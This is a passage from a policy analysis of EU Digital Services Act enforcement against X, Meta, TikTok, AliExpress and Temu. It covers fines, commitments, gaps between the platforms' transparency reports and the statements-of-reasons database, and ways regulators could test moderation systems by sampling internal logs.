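| X | 18 December 2023 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | Verification badges, advert archive, researcher access |
| TikTok | 19 February 2024 | Binding commitments, 5 December 2025 | Advert archive |
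| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 | Assessing and reducing the risk of illegal products |
| Meta | 30 April 2024 | Binding commitments, 30 November 2026 | Reporting illegal content and contesting decisions |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 | Assessing the risk of illegal products |

These cases took between 19 and 31 months. Researchers can download the database's daily files for only 540 days (about 18 months), so they would need their own copies to check a decision against the original records.

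### X: a fine, but no ruling on moderation

The Commission suspected both X and Meta of breaking the rules on content moderation, among other things, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission maintains pressure on X, Meta*. Its decision against X in December 2025, the first finding of non-compliance under the Act, concerned breaches outside content moderation: users could buy a "verified" badge without a meaningful identity check, the public archive of adverts lacked information, and X obstructed researchers' access to public data.

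On 15 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting these breaches (BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026)). X is also challenging the fine in court, and the United States has announced it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

The moderation part of the case has moved more slowly. In February 2026, Virkkunen pointed to ongoing actions against X and Meta in a reply about how platforms let users report content and seek redress (MLex's *Very large platforms' user reporting actively monitored, EU commission says* (2026)). The Commission had also opened an investigation in January into X's recommender systems and Grok, the AI chatbot on X. The Commission's list of actions up to 6 November 2026 includes no outcome on X's moderation.

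### Meta: easier reports and fuller complaints

Meta's case concerned how users report illegal content and contest moderation decisions, and it led to the first commitments the Commission has accepted from the company under the Act. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram offered neither a simple way to report illegal content nor an effective way to challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It said the reporting process contained unnecessary steps and appeared to use "dark patterns", designs that confuse or discourage users. Meta denied any breach, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*.

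This allegation is much easier to check than one about how accurate moderation is. An official with an ordinary account can count the clicks needed to report a post and see whether a complaint form has room for an explanation. Neither check requires access to Meta's software or a judgement about whether a post broke a rule.

On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The table lists the main changes described in The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

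| Part of the process | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the form for illegal content | 11 to 20 clicks | No more than two clicks |
| Giving a reason | The user writes a legal explanation | The user picks a common category, such as fraud |
| Entering a name and the post's address | The user types them | Meta fills them in for signed-in users |
| Contesting a moderation decision | No way to explain or give evidence | A text box and up to three attached files |

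Meta will also separate reports of illegal content from reports of breaches of its terms, and stop prompting users to consult a lawyer before reporting.

These changes will affect Meta's published figures. Facebook and Instagram reported about 244,000 actions after ordinary notices of illegal content in the second half of 2025. That number could rise sharply in 2027 simply because reporting has become easier. Better evidence from users could also raise the share of decisions that Meta reverses, even if its original decisions are no worse. Because the deadline falls at the end of March, the report for January to June 2027 may cover about three months under the old forms and three under the new ones.

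A better complaint form won't necessarily lead to better decisions. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, quotes Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship. Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries, and account holders told it that their attempts to seek redress under the Act had mostly failed. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will review the attached evidence and what part software will play, and wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting unlawful suspensions. People who contact such an organisation are likely to have had bad experiences, so these reports can't be used to estimate how often Meta gets complaints wrong, but her questions are reasonable for the Commission to ask as it monitors the commitments.

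The Commission told Ströbele Romero that ending this part of the case does not mean it found Meta compliant with every rule on reporting content. It can open new proceedings but currently has none against Meta on content moderation or complaints. It is still investigating Meta over misleading adverts and disinformation, the visibility of political content, and the lack of a tool for outsiders to monitor elections in real time.

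### TikTok: adverts and design

TikTok's cases have so far established less about moderation. In August 2024 the Commission bound TikTok to its commitment to withdraw the TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU. In December 2025 it accepted commitments on TikTok's archive of adverts, according to European Interest's *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on transparency in advertising*. It has also reached preliminary findings on researchers' access to data and on TikTok's addictive design.

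In its latest findings, from 6 November 2026, the Commission alleges that TikTok's recommender system draws users of the "For You" feed into repeated videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of these problems, but that investigators found the company had not analysed them properly or introduced suitable safeguards.

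In this case, the Commission compared the company's description of a risk with other evidence about its system, and it could use the same method for moderation. If TikTok cited its published recall of 0.938 as evidence that it catches most violations, the Commission could ask how TikTok chose the sample, which probably consisted mostly of posts that software or users had already flagged.

### AliExpress: a judgement on detection

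AliExpress received the largest fine under the Act so far, and its case comes closest to a ruling on how well moderation software works. The Commission found that the marketplace had not diligently assessed the risk of spreading illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, or taken effective measures against it (European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The company had not properly assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products and had overestimated its system for detecting and removing illegal ones, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*.

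The Commission could fine AliExpress for misjudging its system when assessing risks, but not simply for low precision or recall, because the law sets no minimum for either. This gives other platforms a reason to measure their tools honestly. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) advises that platforms must be able to support their assessments with robust evidence and meaningful metrics.

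The decision against Temu follows similar reasoning. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an article from a campaign group that supports stricter enforcement.

AliExpress also shows that good records can reveal little about poor enforcement. In the November 2023 sample of statements, it was the only very large platform that gave reasons specific to individual products. But those statements described products AliExpress had restricted, while the Commission's complaint was largely about illegal products that stayed on sale.

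AliExpress objected that the fine was disproportionate and did not reflect its improvements (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The fine covers conduct until at least June 2025, when the Commission accepted commitments from the company. AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit a plan for fixing the remaining faults, and said it would appeal (DW). A court may therefore have to decide how much evidence the Commission needs to show that a company has overrated its detection system.

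### No fine for a false record

The Commission did not cite false or missing statements of reasons (Articles 17 and 24(5)) or transparency reports (Articles 15 and 42) when it announced the grounds for its three fines. Meta's commitments, under Articles 16 and 20, cover the forms users fill in, not the records Meta files.

The private audits give some indication of which duties the Commission has investigated, because several auditors refused to assess any duty under investigation. BDO left out ten of X's obligations for this reason in 2025 but still reached conclusions on all four articles about records. The Commission was therefore probably not investigating X's records at the time, despite the contradictions in them.

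Facebook is the exception. Its first auditor, EY, reached no conclusion on Articles 17(1) and 24(5), which suggests the Commission was investigating whether Meta gave users statements and filed them in the database. The investigation into the visibility of political content could raise this question, because if Meta shows a user's political posts to fewer people, it may have to give the user a statement and file a copy. But the Commission says it has no open proceedings on Meta's moderation, so it may have dropped the question or may not regard it as a moderation issue.

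LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube, which have the largest relative gaps between their reports and the database, have faced little formal action. For LinkedIn, the Commission's list includes only requests for information and a commissioner's statement, and for YouTube it includes only requests for information. The Commission opened proceedings against Snapchat in March 2026, but these concern children's safety.

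Timing explains part of this. The first reports under the common template were due at the end of February 2026. If the Commission had opened a case the next day and finished it as quickly as Temu's, it would not have reached a decision until autumn 2027. Unclear definitions are another obstacle, because it is hard to show that a company misreported "partially automated" decisions when the term is undefined. Neither explanation applies to X's failure to file any statements on 52 days in the summer of 2025. The duty to file had applied for almost two years by then, and a list of dates is enough to prove the gap.

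### The workshop of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the European Commission met very large services and national coordinators to discuss the database and the transparency reports. *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* lists topics including the reports' format, the use of category labels, data quality and inconsistencies between the database and the reports. The meeting was meant to identify the main difficulties in reporting and ways to address them.

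The Commission wrote that data in both disclosures must be "complete, accurate and comparable". The participants said they were willing to cooperate and to publish the most accurate data possible. The published summary mentions no new definitions, deadlines or penalties.

The meeting matters mainly because the Commission discussed these problems directly with the companies that file the data, so none of them can easily claim in future that it did not know the two sources disagreed. Cooperation is also a sensible way to settle what "solely automated" means, since a fine would punish one company without necessarily helping the others fill in the form. But companies already had to file accurate reasons, and a promise to do better is hard to assess without a target, such as the share of decisions that must have a matching statement.

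### How a regulator could test moderation directly

The Commission's powers are broad enough for much stronger tests than outsiders can run. The simplest would compare a platform's internal log of restrictions with the database. At LinkedIn, this could settle whether the roughly 3.9 million own-initiative actions missing from the database were exempt spam. Officials could request the log, pick 400 of the unmatched actions at random and look at the content. The share that was exempt spam would then be known to within about five percentage points, at 95% confidence:

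margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

LinkedIn's gap would be mostly lawful if nearly all 400 were spam, but if half were harassment or fake job adverts, LinkedIn would have failed to file almost two million statements.

Testing the moderation model itself would take more work. Officials, like auditors, could have people label a sample of posts from the logs, and then run the same posts through the current model. The labels would reveal past mistakes, and the new run would show whether a software update had changed the results. Using real posts would avoid the risk that a platform recognises officials' test accounts and treats them differently. Officials also wouldn't need to publish illegal material to see whether the software catches it.

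The Commission's hate speech tests under its code of conduct are more limited. They show how platforms respond when organisations report posts, but not what the software would have done without a report. In the AliExpress decision, the Commission assessed how well a detection system worked, but the decision's value as a precedent depends on the evidence behind it. A finding based on samples from internal logs would be a direct test of the system, while one based on gaps in the company's own analysis would mainly show that the analysis was poor.

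User complaints can help officials decide what to investigate. After the AliExpress fine, the Dutch coordinator stressed that users' reports and complaints remain important (ACM's *European Commission imposes fine of 550 million euros on AliExpress*). Similarly, GFF's complaint about TikTok's vague explanations could give a regulator reason to compare the notices users received with the public copies.

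### Cost, secrecy and simpler rules

Platforms have some fair objections to these duties. They must report many of the same decisions twice, in the database and in their reports, under definitions that remain unclear. They also pay a supervisory fee on top of the costs of compliance and an annual audit.

Article 42(5) of the Act already lets a company remove information from the public versions of its risk assessments and audits if publishing it would reveal confidential information, create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. The company must give regulators its reasons. The exception does not cover the six-monthly transparency reports, so a company cannot use it to withhold its precision or recall figures.

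The risk of evasion depends on what a platform publishes. A scammer who learned that a filter ignores messages with fewer than five words could exploit that immediately, but learning that the filter's recall was 52% would help much less. Regulators can therefore keep thresholds and test posts secret while publishing error rates, sample sizes and the share of missing statements.

Courts have so far been reluctant to delay disclosure. Amazon won a temporary exemption from publishing information about its advertisers, but the EU's highest court overturned it after the Commission appealed, according to Peers. Several pornography sites have also failed to get such exemptions. These disputes concern adverts rather than moderation, so they are only a rough guide to how courts would treat objections to publishing moderation data.

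Calculating the totals in each report from the database would simplify reporting, because platforms would count each restriction only once. But the two disclosures would then always agree, so outsiders would lose the mismatches that now reveal missing statements. The database also could not supply the number of complaints, reversals or exempt spam removals. A safer change would be to let platforms file once and require auditors to compare a random sample from the internal logs with the database each year. This would cut the duplicated work and still check the public record against a separate source.
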